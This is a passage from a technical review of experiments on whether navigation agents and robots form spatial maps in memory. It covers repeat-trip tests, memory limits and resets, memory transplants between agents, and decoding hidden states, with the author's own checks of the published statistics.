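*RL²* (2016) reported a similar comparison before Dhiman and colleagues, who believed that theirs was the first study of navigation by deep reinforcement learning to measure how well agents reuse what they learn in unseen mazes. The result in *RL²* was more encouraging. A recurrent network trained on 1,000 small mazes, making two attempts in each and keeping its memory between them. In 1,000 new mazes of the same size, its successful paths averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. In larger mazes, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. The second path was at least as short as the first in 91.7% of the small mazes and 71.4% of the large ones. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. It also did not improve after the second attempt, with paths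 in the small mazes averaging between 42 and 44 steps on the third to fifth attempts.

*A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) reports similar behaviour in an agent whose network uses attention, a mechanism for looking up earlier observations. The agent explored a new maze until it found the goal, then went straight there in its second episode. An agent with an LSTM memory did this too, but had more trouble remembering where the goal was.

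In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained a recurrent network to cross mazes on a 10×10 grid. Randomly placed obstacles blocked about 30% of the squares. The agent could detect only the 3×3 block of squares around it and moved one square at a time. Whenever it reached the goal, the program returned it to the start of the same maze without changing its hidden state.

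Jin and Jia trained the network with an evolutionary method. In each generation, a program made 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network, ran them in 200 new mazes, and shifted the network's weights towards those of the copies that did best. The score depended on the length of a copy's final successful path in a maze, so a long first search did not lower the score if it led to a short path later. Training took about 8,000 generations and used about 1.6 million mazes, each discarded after one generation.

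In 10,000 unseen mazes, the trained agent reached the goal 96% of the time, and its final paths had an average optimality of 0.92, where 1 is the shortest path. Jin and Jia report that its paths typically began with detours and became shorter over repeated trips. They also report that untrained networks and networks without gates (the parts that control what a recurrent memory keeps) rarely improved in this way. Since the agent had never seen these mazes before, it must have learned something about each one during its trips.

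It is less clear what the agent learned. With obstacles scattered at random, a maze often has several routes of similar length, so an agent that remembered only the direction of the goal could head that way and step around obstacles. Wijmans and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind, the Bug algorithm, and running one in the same mazes as the agent would show how much of the 0.92 depends on knowing the layout. Jin and Jia caution that shorter repeat trips do not show whether an agent has encoded spatial relationships or memorised patterns, and they then altered parts of the agent's hidden state to find out.

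Several differences could explain why these agents improved and Dhiman and colleagues' agent did not. Jin and Jia used far more mazes, but the agent in *RL²* improved after training on only 1,000, so the number of mazes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perception was also easier for Jin and Jia's agent, which received obstacles as labelled squares and did not have to pick out walls in an image or track its heading. Its training rewarded only the final path, whereas Dhiman and colleagues' agent could earn points by collecting apples while it wandered. It also always restarted from the same place. An agent that restarts somewhere random must work out where it is and cannot just repeat its last walk. None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so their results do not show which difference was decisive.

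### How often the agent met a short route in training

An agent may also fail to take a short route because it had little reason to look for one during training. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, tested this with agents in a single square maze, where the goal was at the end of a corridor along the top. A pink wall in the middle of the corridor was sometimes missing, leaving a gap that gave the agent a shorter way in. Each agent trained with a fixed probability $p$ that the gap would be open in any episode.

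All the agents quickly learned the long way round. By the end of training, those with $p = 0.1$ used the gap in about half the episodes in which it was open, while those with $p$ of 0.3 or more used it nearly every time. Liu and Borisyuk think the $p = 0.1$ agents might have caught up if trained longer. All the agents had the same network, senses and maze, so a tester who saw a $p = 0.1$ agent walk past the gap could not conclude that its design prevented it from using the gap.

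Taking the gap does not show that an agent has a map either. The agents had practised this route in training, so it was not novel in the sense animal researchers use. The missing pink wall was also a visible cue, and an agent could learn a fixed response to it.

This result is a reason for caution about Dhiman and colleagues' two-route mazes. They generated their training mazes by depth-first search, which normally leaves exactly one route between any two points. If they added no extra openings, their agent had never had to choose between a longer and a shorter route before the test, and this lack of practice would partly explain why its choices were no better than chance. The agent's failure to improve on repeat trips is stronger evidence against map use, because even a maze with only one route has dead ends that an agent with a good memory would avoid the second time.

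### Route memory also shortens repeat trips

An agent without a map can make its second trip shorter than its first by storing the path it took, deleting every loop, including each walk into a dead end and back, and following what remains. It doesn't need to compare routes or know anything about places it did not visit. *Rapid Learning of Spatial Representations for Goal-Directed Navigation* (2022) describes a robot that improved in a related way in an open arena. After finding the goal by random search, the robot assigned values to the places it had passed through, and on later runs it followed those places to the goal. It improved most between the first run and the second. When it found the goal quickly the first time, its second run tended to be less direct because it had seen less of the arena.

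Replaying the same moves is not enough when an agent starts from a different place. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* (2022) reports that an agent with a 3×3 view learned to exploit new mazes even though the program moved it to a random position after every reward. But such an agent could still wander until it reached part of a route it knew, then follow that route to the goal. It could also have learned little besides the goal's location. Giving the agent the goal's coordinates from the beginning, as in PointGoal navigation, rules out the second possibility, because any improvement must then come from what the agent learned about the way there.

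A path through places the agent has never visited is harder to attribute to route memory. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes an agent that received a record of only one roundabout path to a reward and then took the shortest route, often through places not in the record. *From Memories to Maps* interprets this as a sign that the agent had learned the Euclidean geometry of its environment. The agent could use that geometry to find the direct line to the reward, so Bennett's objection to novel routes applies here as it does to the blind agent.

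## Erasing or limiting memory

An agent that improves on its second trip has stored something from its first, but the improvement does not show what it stored or how long the information lasts. The simplest memory intervention is to take some of the memory away and see how much worse the agent gets. A tester can limit the agent to its last $k$ observations, so that the more distant past is always missing. Alternatively, the tester can set the hidden state to zero at intervals, so that the agent starts again from nothing and builds up its memory until the next reset. Wijmans and colleagues limited the memory of their blind agent, and Janny and colleagues reset the memory of a real robot. (With an explicit map, a tester can delete the map itself and leave the rest of the agent alone.)

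### Keeping only the last k observations

A recurrent network does not keep a list of observations from which a tester could delete the old ones. Its hidden state at step 500 mixes traces of everything since step 1. Wijmans and colleagues therefore rebuilt the state before every action. With $k = 100$, for example, their program at step 500 would set the memory to zero, pass observations 401 to 500 through the network in order, and let the agent act on the result. At step 501 it would discard that state and start from zero again with observations 402 to 501. In general,

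$$(h_{t-k}, c_{t-k}) = (0,0), \qquad (h_i,c_i)=\text{LSTM}\big(o_i,(h_{i-1},c_{i-1})\big)\ \text{ for } i=t-k+1,\dots,t$$

They call $k$ the memory budget. The weights and observations stay the same. Each observation includes the goal's coordinates and the agent's position and heading, so even an agent with a budget of one step can work out the direction of the goal.

With $k = 1$, the agent reached almost none of its goals. This is weak evidence about maps, because without memory the blind agent cannot detect collisions either. If a wall stops it, its next observation has the same position, heading and goal as the last, so it will tend to choose the same action again and may push against the wall until time runs out.

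The agent's performance kept improving until its memory budget reached about 1,000 steps, half the maximum length of an episode. The agent walks 89 metres on average in that many steps. If it used its memory only to notice collisions, performance would have levelled off at a budget of a few steps.

The figure of 1,000 depends on the length of the episodes as well as on the network. A budget of $k$ has no effect on episodes that the agent finishes within $k$ steps, because the rebuilt memory is identical to the normal one. At 89 metres per 1,000 steps, the agent covers about 9 centimetres per step. The farthest goals were 30 metres away, and even a path 1.6 times that long would take only about 540 steps. Most episodes probably ended well before step 1,000, so the curve would have levelled off around there even if the agent could remember much more. The experiment shows that observations from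 hundreds of steps back matter in the longer episodes, but it does not find the limit of the agent's memory. The 89 metres is also not the size of a map, since an agent can walk that far inside one apartment.

### Training agents under the same limit

Wijmans and colleagues point out a further weakness. They trained the agent with unlimited memory and restricted its memory only afterwards, so it was working in conditions it had not encountered in training. A rebuilt memory resembles that of an agent that started $k$ steps ago, but an agent that had actually started there might have moved differently.

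As a check, they trained new agents with a fixed memory budget from the start. These agents did better than the original agent when it was cut to the same budget, so part of the original agent's loss came from the unfamiliar conditions rather than from missing information. The new agents' performance also tended to rise with the budget, but even with the largest budget, 256 steps or about 23 metres of walking, they did not match the agent with unlimited memory. Larger budgets required too much computation, since training with a budget of 128 steps already takes 128 times as much.

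Lack of memory may not explain the whole shortfall at 256 steps. Performance did not rise smoothly with the budget, and Wijmans and colleagues suspect a side effect of the training method. Rebuilding the memory at every step effectively multiplies the batch size by $k$, and very large batches can produce networks that do worse in new situations.

An agent trained with limited memory can also learn to get around the limit. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, describe agents that had to use a cue long after seeing it, although their networks could look back over only three or five past inputs. Some agents waited for a time that depended on the cue, so that the timing carried the information. Others repeatedly turned right and back again if they had seen a particular cue, so their latest observations at the decision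 point showed which cue it had been. A blind agent could do something similar just by following a wall. If it keeps the wall on its left, its last few positions show which way round the obstacle it is going, even after the decision itself has dropped out of memory. A good score with limited memory therefore does not prove that the agent could do without older information.

### Resetting the memory of a real robot

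Janny and colleagues ran 262 episodes on a real robot and erased its memory at regular intervals in some of them. Unlike the blind agent, this robot has a colour camera. Its network receives the camera image, the distances to nearby surfaces measured by four depth sensors, the goal's coordinates relative to the start, and the robot's last action. It also receives two estimates of the robot's position and speed, one from wheel sensors (odometry) and one from a program that uses a laser scanner. Three times a second, the network chooses one of 28 combinations of forward speed and turning speed.

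The memory is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM:

$$h_t = \text{GRU}(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ stands for all the inputs at step $t$, and $\pi$ turns the hidden state into an action. Setting $h_{t-1}$ to zero erases the robot's memory of earlier steps but doesn't change its current inputs, so it can still see a doorway in front of it.

In their standard set-up, Janny and colleagues clear the robot's memory once its sensors place it within 2 metres of the goal. They compared this with extra resets every 30, 10 or 3 seconds, and with never clearing the memory. The robot's top speed was 0.7 metres per second, so it could travel at most 21, 7 or 2.1 metres between the extra resets. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published success rates.

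| When the memory was cleared | SR (%) | 95% interval for SR | SPL | SPL ÷ SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only near the goal (standard) | 100 | 78–100 | 63.3 | 0.63 |
| Near the goal and every 30 seconds | 85 | 64–95 | 58.9 | 0.69 |
| Near the goal and every 10 seconds | 80 | 58–92 | 59.9 | 0.75 |
| Near the goal and every 3 seconds | 75 | 53–89 | 55.9 | 0.75 |
| Never | 40 | 22–61 | 32.3 | 0.81 |

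Janny and colleagues report 14 episodes for every row, but most of the percentages do not fit that number. The success rate could be 71.4%, 78.6% or 85.7%, for example, but not 75% or 80%. The lower four rows fit 20 episodes exactly, with 17, 16, 15 and 8 successes. The standard row probably does come from 14 episodes, because its figures also appear in another of their comparisons beside a score of 92.9%, which is 13 out of 14.

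If so, the standard robot had an easier set of trips. Its overall success rate of 92.5% came from 20 trips run four times each (74 successes in 80 runs). It always failed one of those trips, so the set of 14 presumably left that trip out. The 92.5% is therefore a fairer baseline than the 100%.

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

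where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of episodes and $z$ is 1.96. For 15 successes in 20 it gives 53% to 89%, and for 74 in 80 it gives 85% to 97%. Janny and colleagues report that performance fell steadily as resets became more frequent, but 17, 16 and 15 successes differ by only one trip each, which is far too little to establish a trend. There is somewhat better evidence that regular resets do some harm. Together, the three conditions had 12 failures in 60 runs, compared with 6 in 80 for the standard robot. Chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred if the runs were independent. They were not, because the robot repeated the same trips, so this is only a rough guide.

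The resets lowered SPL by causing failures, and there is no sign that the robot took longer routes when it did arrive. Average efficiency on successful trips was higher with resets than without, probably because the failures were mostly on harder trips that would have had roundabout paths anyway. Janny and colleagues attribute the failures to the robot forgetting which parts of the building it has explored and getting stuck, which is consistent with the figures.

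The largest effect in the table came from clearing the memory near the goal, which raised SR from 40% to 100%. That difference is much too large to be explained by chance or a different set of trips. Janny and colleagues link the low score to the way the task specifies the goal, as fixed coordinates relative to a starting point now far behind the robot. When its memory wasn't cleared near the goal, the robot tended to stop too early. Its efficiency of 0.81 on successful trips fits this account, since stopping early makes a trip fail without lengthening the path. A tester who erased the memory only near the goal might conclude that the robot does better without memory.

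### Other losses that look like a lost map

Memory may contain the agent's sense of where the goal lies. To steer, Janny and colleagues' robot has to convert the goal's fixed coordinates into a direction and distance from its current position:

$$g_t = R(-\theta_t)\,(g_0 - p_t)$$

where $g_0$ is the goal relative to the start, $p_t$ and $\theta_t$ are the robot's position and heading, and $R$ is a rotation. Suppose the goal is 10 metres straight ahead of the start. Once the robot has driven 6 metres forward and turned 90 degrees to the left, the goal is 4 metres away on its right. The position readings are noisy, and Janny and colleagues think the network uses its memory to filter out the noise. They had also trained it to predict $g_t$ from its hidden state, which encouraged it to store the goal's relative position there. Zeroing the state alone could leave the robot confused about the goal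 as well as ignorant of the building.

The remedy was to treat the place of each reset as a new start. The position reading returns to zero, and the goal is restated relative to that place, for example as "4 metres to the right". This changes the robot's inputs as well as its memory, so the large improvement near the goal could come from the restated coordinates rather than the erasure. The blind agent doesn't need this remedy, because its position readings are exact and it can convert the goal's coordinates again at every step.

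Erasing or shortening an agent's memory may also give the network an input it never met in training. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to follow written directions using its current camera image and eight earlier ones. In one test, the agent succeeded in 62.7% of episodes with all eight earlier images, 18.0% with four, and none with no earlier images. With no earlier images it never chose to stop, so it failed every episode even if it passed close to the goal. Training always included eight earlier images, so the collapse could reflect the unfamiliar input more than the missing information. When the memory was shortened during training instead, success fell by only 3.3 points. The two results are not directly comparable, because the second comes from a single network of each kind and uses a different threshold for stopping, but the contrast is a strong reason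 not to test an agent by removing part of a memory that was always full in training.

A zero state is familiar to most recurrent networks. *StateLinFormer* (2026) notes that navigation agents usually train with their memory reset between trajectories, so every episode begins from the same blank state. But a blank state in the middle of a building is unfamiliar. In the blind agent's training, the blank state always came with a position of zero, but after a cut in memory it might come with a position 12 metres east of the start. Restating the start at each reset, as Janny and colleagues did, removes this mismatch too. It would not help an agent trained with its memory carried over between episodes, because a blank state would be rare anywhere. For such an agent, the tester could substitute its average hidden state or one from an unrelated episode.

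A more thorough remedy is to train a second agent without memory, so that it never depends on something the tester later removes. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) makes this comparison for simulated drones that must avoid other aircraft. The agent with memory, an LSTM, reached the final stage of training, which had ten other aircraft. The paper concludes from the comparison that the task requires memory, but this does not show how much any particular agent relies on its memory.

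Erasing an agent's memory also removes information about the last few moments. Wijmans and colleagues used a simple classifier to detect from the blind agent's hidden state, with 98% accuracy, whether its last action had caused a collision. A moving robot likewise needs a record of its latest motor commands, because its speed takes time to respond to them. If an agent performs poorly for a few steps after every reset, its score falls even if it never had a map. The more often the tester resets the memory, the more of the episode the agent spends recovering.

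A sliding memory budget separates the effect of older information from that of recent collisions better than a reset does. An agent limited to 50 steps and the same agent limited to 500 both remember their latest collisions, so any difference in their performance comes from older information. The blind agent's steady improvement as its budget grows over hundreds of steps is therefore much stronger evidence that it uses older information than its failure at $k = 1$. With periodic resets, the tester can restore recent information by letting the network process the last few observations again before it acts.

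Running the same intervention on trips across open floor would be a useful control. A map of the walls can't help there, so any loss in performance must come from confusion about the goal, an unfamiliar state or forgotten motion. If erasure does much more damage on trips around obstacles, the extra damage is more likely to involve information about the building. The comparison is imperfect, because a robot that moves clumsily will also have more trouble in a narrow doorway than in an empty hall.

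### Memory without a map

If a drop in performance remains after these checks, the agent's choices depend on information from earlier in the episode. This is evidence against a purely reactive rule and against a policy stored entirely in the weights, but not against explanations based on a simpler kind of memory than a map.

For example, an agent that follows walls may have to remember where it first hit an obstacle and which way it turned until it has gone all the way round, which could take hundreds of steps. Another agent might keep a list of dead ends without knowing how they relate to one another, and a third might have a complete floor plan. Suppose each explores a dead-end corridor, comes out, and then loses its memory. The last two may both go back in, one because it has lost its note about that corridor and the other because it has lost the whole plan. The wall follower may set off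 the wrong way round the obstacle. All three take longer paths, and the score alone cannot distinguish them. In the drone study, the memory held information about the drone's own position and its distance to the nearest aircraft, which is spatial and clearly useful but is not a layout of places.

Erasing memory is even less informative about planning, which Janny and colleagues looked for by other means. In an open office where most of the obstacles are visible, a robot that plans could choose a good route from its current view after every reset, and its score would barely change. The tester also can't predict any particular new route from a blank memory.

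## Transplanting one agent's memory into another

Wijmans and colleagues gave one blind agent the memory of another, and this experiment is their main evidence that the agents build maps. If an agent does better with a memory from another agent's trip, that memory must contain something it can use. Erasing an agent's memory gives weaker evidence, because it usually makes the agent worse, and the same lower score can result from losing many different things.

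### The procedure

The first agent starts at a place S in a building that is new to it and walks to a target T, as in any PointGoal episode. When it stops at T, the experimenters copy its final hidden state, all 3,072 numbers, into a second agent called the probe. The probe has the same senses and network design as the first agent, but its own weights. It starts its trip with the copied state, where an ordinary agent would start with zeros:

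$$(h_0, c_0)^{\text{probe}} = (h_{\text{final}}, c_{\text{final}})^{\text{agent}}$$

The probe must then either repeat the trip from S to T or return from T to S. Both agents use the same coordinates, with the origin at S, so a wall 3 metres east of S has the same position for both. On the return trip, the probe starts where the first agent stopped, facing the same way, and only the goal has changed. On the repeat trip, it starts at S with the first agent's final heading. The probe makes no trip if the first agent fails to reach T, which removes about 50 of the 1,008 test episodes.

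The probe has to learn how to use an inherited memory. Wijmans and colleagues trained it in the same scenes and with the same reinforcement learning method as the first agent, using the first agent's final states as the probe's starting memories. This training changed only the probe's weights and gave the first agent no reward, so the first agent had no incentive to store information for the probe. The test buildings were new to both agents, so everything the probe initially knew about a building, apart from its starting heading, came from the copied memory.

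The first agent had an SPL of 62.9 and the probe had 85.0, each with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The probe did equally well in both directions, within the margin of error. It also took more direct paths than the first agent and rarely followed walls.

Wijmans and colleagues note that the best sighted agents known at the time had an SPL of 84 on this task, and they conclude that a blind agent's memory is as valuable as vision. But the comparison favours the probe, because it had the memory of a completed trip and skipped the episodes the first agent had failed. The sighted agents were visiting each building for the first time and had to attempt every episode.

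### How much of the gain comes from the memory

The inherited memory doesn't account for all of the 22-point difference between 62.9 and 85.0. The first agent's score includes a zero for about one episode in twenty. The probe attempts only the episodes the first agent completed, and on those the first agent's SPL was about 66. The probe is also a separately trained network, and it trained only on trips that a first agent had completed. Its starting heading is left over from a walk through the building and might offer a small clue. Any of these differences could raise the probe's score even if it inherited nothing.

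Two controls measure the effect of these differences. In one, the probe starts with a memory of all zeros. In the other, the experimenters lead an untrained network with random weights along the trained agent's path and give the probe the resulting hidden state. The probe with the trained agent's memory beat both controls by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success rate. The untrained network's memory was no better than zeros.

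| Navigator | Starting memory | SPL from S to T |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, all episodes | Zeros | 62.9 |
| First agent, completed episodes only | Zeros | about 66 |
| Probe | Zeros | about 72 |
| Probe | Untrained network's final state | about 72 |
| Probe | Trained agent's final state | 85.0 |

The approximate values are calculated from the published ones. A probe with an empty memory already scores about 9 points more than the first agent. About 3 of those points come from omitting failed episodes, and the source of the other 6 is unclear. The fair estimate of the memory's contribution is therefore 13 points, which is still a large effect. Four more successes in every hundred trips would add roughly 4 points at most, so most of the 13 must come from shorter paths.

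Wijmans and colleagues also consider a bias in the opposite direction: a probe with a useless memory might have a harder task than the first agent, because it has to learn to ignore what it inherits. Such a probe should then score lower than the first agent, but both controls scored higher. They appear to have trained a separate probe for each kind of starting memory. If so, the controls also avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs that affects many erasure tests, because a probe that always began with zeros would have been trained on them.

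The untrained control is weak because an LSTM with random weights forgets quickly. Its gates usually keep about half of each stored number at each step, so only about a thousandth of the original value remains after ten steps. The untrained network had walked the whole path, but its final state probably held little about anything except the end. The control therefore shows that an LSTM does not automatically store a useful record of a walk, but not that the trained memory is better than a plain record of the walk. To test that, the experimenters could give another probe a list of the positions the first agent had passed through. If that probe also scored 85, the trained agent's memory could be no more than a record of its route.

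### Cutting out the loops

The probe could save distance by leaving out the first agent's wasted loops or by crossing parts of the floor where the first agent had never been, but only the second would be a novel route.

The first agent made many loops that the second could leave out. Wijmans and colleagues checked 216 randomly chosen episodes by hand and found at least one excursion in 62% of them. They define an excursion as a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop, such as a walk into a dead end and back. The average excursion lasted 101 steps and covered 8.23 metres. With 0.95 excursions per episode, the first agent wasted nearly 8 metres per episode on average.

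To compare the two agents' paths, they used a measure based on the Chamfer distance. For each point on one path, it takes the walkable distance to the nearest point on the other path, and then averages these distances:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\ \min_{b \in B}\ \text{dist}(a,b)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two paths, stored as lists of positions, and $|A|$ is the number of positions in $A$. The printed formula swaps the lengths of the two lists, evidently by mistake. $D$ depends on the order of the paths. Suppose the first agent walks 10 metres down a hall, detouring to the back of a 4-metre-deep alcove halfway along, and the probe walks straight down the hall. The first agent's path is 18 metres long, and the 8 metres in the alcove are on average 2 metres from the probe's path, so $D(\text{agent}, \text{probe})$ is 16/18, or about 0.89 metres. Every point on the probe's path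 also lies on the first agent's path, so $D(\text{probe}, \text{agent})$ is zero.

The difference between the two values measures how much looping the probe has removed. With the trained agent's memory it was 0.52 metres on the repeat trip and 0.51 on the return trip. With an empty memory it was 0.21 on both, and with the untrained network's memory it was 0.23 and 0.25. As with SPL, part of the effect also appears in the controls, and the trained agent's memory adds about 0.3 metres. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the probe is more efficient because it removes excursions. However, a shorter path will nearly always contain fewer loops, whatever made it shorter, so this result does little to explain the improvement.

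An agent can remove loops with only a memory of its route, so doing this does not require a map. Some evidence for such a process comes from a decoder that Wijmans and colleagues trained to recover the first agent's past positions from its memory. The decoder made larger errors for positions on excursions, and they suggest that the probe takes shortcuts partly because the first agent has forgotten its detours. An agent that plans would benefit from remembering which paths were dead ends.

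The equal scores in both directions rule out a route memory that is a list of movements, such as "forward 5 metres, then left", because an agent walking the other way could make little use of the list unless it could reverse it. They don't rule out a chain of positions, which is as easy to follow backwards as forwards, particularly for an agent that always knows its exact coordinates. The probe was also trained to make return trips, so it could have learned to read such a chain from the end.

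### How new the routes were

To test whether the probe crossed new ground, Wijmans and colleagues measured $D(\text{probe}, \text{agent})$, the average distance from the probe's path to the nearest point on the first agent's path. A probe that only retraced part of that path would score zero. They used only episodes in which the first agent's SPL was below its average of 62.9, since a nearly perfect first path leaves little room for a better one. The mean distance was 0.32 metres on the repeat trip (99% interval 0.299 to 0.341) and 0.55 metres on the return trip (0.52 to 0.588), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

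The distances are small, though, compared with a single forward step of 0.25 metres. A real shortcut on part of the trip could produce a mean of about 0.32 metres. If the first agent had walked along two sides of a square room 4 metres wide and the probe crossed it diagonally, the diagonal would be on average 1 metre from the old path. If that crossing made up a third of the probe's trip and the rest followed the old path, the mean for the whole trip would be 0.33 metres. Wijmans and colleagues describe this kind of shortcut, with a probe that takes the hypotenuse across a room.

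But the probe could get a similar figure while taking the same route through the building. The agents' simulated bodies are 0.2 metres wide. In a corridor 1 metre wide, an agent that hugs the wall keeps its centre about 0.1 metres from it, while an agent in the middle is 0.5 metres from it. Their paths are about 0.4 metres apart, although they pass through the same doors in the same order. Since the first agent usually followed walls and the probe rarely did, this must account for some of the measured distance, but an average cannot show how much.

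The measure also needs a control, because Wijmans and colleagues report the distance only for the probe with the trained agent's memory. A probe with an empty memory would stray from the earlier path too, perhaps further, because it would have no information about where that path was. Distance from the old path is evidence of a useful memory only when the new path is also short. Restricting the test to the first agent's worse trips makes the average distance larger than it would be over all episodes, as their plots show.

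Bennett's objection applies even when the probe clearly crosses new floor, because the probe, like the first agent, can head for the goal across open space. Wijmans and colleagues think the memory contains predictions that unvisited areas are free to walk through, but the probe may make those predictions itself. It has trained in hundreds of scenes, and its weights could encode that the space between two sides of a room is usually empty.

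A tester could get stronger evidence by counting the trips on which the probe got past an obstacle without bumping into it first, on a side where the first agent had never been. Chance and good general habits would produce some such trips, so the tester would compare the count with that of a probe with an empty memory.

### The probe learned to read the memory

The most serious objection is that the probe was trained to extract information from first agents' memories. Its performance therefore shows that the memory contains usable information about the building, but not that the first agent used that information, much less planned with it. Similarly, a phone's location log can contain enough information for its owner to work out a shorter way home, even though the phone does no planning. Menzel's study did not have this weakness, because the chimpanzee that chose the route was using its own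 memory.

One reply is that the information is there only because of how the first agent trained. An untrained network's memory gave the probe no benefit. The first agent's reward depended on reaching its own goal, and reinforcement learning tends to preserve information that helps earn reward. The first agent also did worse when it could use only its last few hundred observations. It is therefore reasonable to think the first agent used at least some of what the probe later found.

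This reply has a gap. The first agent's network had two outputs, a choice of action and an estimate of the reward still to come. The learning algorithm uses the estimate to judge actions during training, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions afterwards. Since the agent earned reward by reducing its walking distance to the goal, a good estimate depends on where the walls are. Both outputs came from the same LSTM, so training could have led the network to store facts about the walls to improve the estimate, even if those facts never influenced the agent's actions. If they did influence its actions, the agent might have used them only in a modest way, such as to recognise that it had already tried a certain direction.

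Wijmans and colleagues also tested how useful the memory was by itself. They trained a probe without position or heading readings, leaving it only the inherited memory and its own last action. It had to track its position by counting its movements and allowing for collisions. This probe often reached goals up to 5 metres away. The return trip was easier because the probe started with its back to the first agent's route, so it could make progress just by turning round and walking forward. The result strengthens the case that the memory contains spatial information, but the objection still applies because this probe needed even more help in training. It learned to turn round only after Wijmans and colleagues added a reward for turning towards the shortest path.

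### Putting the memory back into the same agent

A test without a trained reader would answer the objection directly. The tester would let the agent walk from S to T, then give it S as its new goal without resetting its memory or changing its weights. For comparison, the same agent would make the same return trip with an empty memory and T as its new origin, which to the agent is an ordinary episode in a new building. If it took shorter paths with its memory than without, that would show that it could use its own stored information for a goal it had not been pursuing when it stored it.

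A failure would be weaker evidence, because the final hidden state comes from just after the agent decides to stop. Nothing followed that moment in training, so the agent might stop again. Repeating the trip from S to T would add another difficulty, because the agent's position would jump from one end of the building to the other between two steps. A tester could reduce the first problem by changing the goal shortly before the agent arrives, but a goal that changes mid-episode would also be unfamiliar to the agent.

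It would be better to train the agent on several trips per episode from the beginning, without clearing its memory between them. Starting a trip with a full memory would then be normal, and the same weights would both write and read the memory. Jin and Jia trained their agent roughly this way, and later put altered hidden states back into the network that had produced them. But such an agent has learned to reuse its memory, so its success would not prove that the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, which trained on single trips, could do the same.

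Both tasks in the transplant experiment use the two ends of the original walk, which a memory of the route would already connect. A harder test would send the agent or the probe to a third place, ideally one whose best route combines parts of the earlier walk in a new order. If the memory helped as much there as on the way back to S, a stored route would be a poor explanation for the benefit.

### Replications and memories from the wrong building

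As of late 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated the transplant experiment. *Emergence of Intelligent Navigation Behavior in Embodied Agents from Massive-Scale Simulation* (Wijmans, 2022) reports the same finding, but it is Wijmans's doctoral dissertation and an earlier account of the same work. The experiment is also hard to repeat with sighted agents. Wijmans and colleagues explain that these agents already take nearly perfect paths on their first trip, so a probe has almost nothing to improve. Passing a sighted agent's memory to a blind probe might avoid this problem.

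Later studies use related designs for other kinds of memory. *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* moves stored experience between agents built on large language models, from programming tasks to mathematics. It independently varies the stored content and the mechanism that stores and retrieves it, because either could cause an improvement. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) applies the idea to navigation with an explicit map. A later session receives the map and notes from an earlier one, and the experimenters withhold one part at a time. In one condition, the agent keeps the map but gets no help finding its position on it. The blind probe avoids this problem because it shares the first agent's coordinates and always has its position. Another condition in *SuperNav-1.5* changes only the language model that chooses the actions, so different models use the same kind of memory. An implicit map can't be tested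 this way, because another network would first have to learn what the 3,072 numbers mean.

*MemTransfer* (2026) tests whether agents can use a memory when the new task differs from the old experience. In some episodes, a route from the earlier experience is blocked, and the benchmark counts how often the agent tries to enter a blocked square. The same count would be informative for a transplant, although a probe should walk into the new obstacle whether it replays an inherited route or plans correctly with an inherited map, because the memory is out of date. The two would differ only after the collision, when a planner could choose the next-best route and a replaying agent would have to search.

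Giving the probe a memory from a different building would be an easy and useful control, but no published study appears to have done it. Wijmans and colleagues used mismatched memories as a baseline for their decoders, but not for the probe. If a memory from the wrong building helped as much as one from the right building, the benefit could not come from knowledge of the particular layout. If the probe did worse with the wrong memory than with an empty one, it would have to be acting on false information. The donor's goal should have the same coordinates as the probe's, because otherwise the probe might do badly only by mistaking the goal's location.

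In a simulator, the tester could go further and use a mirror image of the same building. Suppose the goal is 10 metres straight ahead, behind a wall, and the short way round is on the left. In the mirrored building the goal has the same coordinates, but the short way is on the right. The tester lets the first agent explore the mirrored building, then gives its memory to a probe in the original one. A probe that relies on the inherited layout should go right and take the longer way, while a probe with an empty memory has no reason to prefer that side. The tester can therefore look for a specific wrong turn instead of a general change in SPL. That turn could still come from route memory rather than planning, because the first agent may itself have gone right. The most informative trials would be those in which the first agent had gone left and only later found that the way on the right was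 shorter.

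## Decoding a map and editing the part of memory that carries it

A transplant replaces all 3,072 numbers in the blind agent's memory at once, so it cannot show which of them matter or what they represent. A more selective intervention starts by training a decoder to read some spatial fact from the hidden state, such as whether a particular door is open. The tester then changes only the part of the state that the decoder relies on and watches what the agent does. If the edited memory marks the door as closed and the agent takes another route, the agent was using that fact.

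The simplest decoder is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and reports an open door if the total $w \cdot h + b$ is positive. To reverse the report, the tester can move the state along the weights until the total becomes its exact negative:

$$h' = h - \frac{2\,(w \cdot h + b)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The edit changes the memory only along $w$. It is certain to change the decoder's output, but it may not change the agent's behaviour even if the agent uses information about doors, because the network may store that information in more than one place and act on a different copy. A change in behaviour is therefore more informative than no change.

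Wijmans and colleagues found a promising target for such an edit. When they penalised their collision classifier for using many numbers, it reached 96% accuracy with only ten of the 3,072, instead of 98%. They did not change those ten numbers to see whether the agent would behave as if it had hit a wall. Their work on floor plans also stops at decoding.

### Floor plans from the blind agent's memory

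To decode a floor plan, Wijmans and colleagues trained a second network to turn the agent's hidden state into a grid of 96 by 96 squares, each marked as walkable floor or not. The decoder did not influence the agent's training. It made predictions only for squares within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been. The researchers tested it on the final hidden states from 5,000 episodes, in buildings new to both the agent and the decoder.

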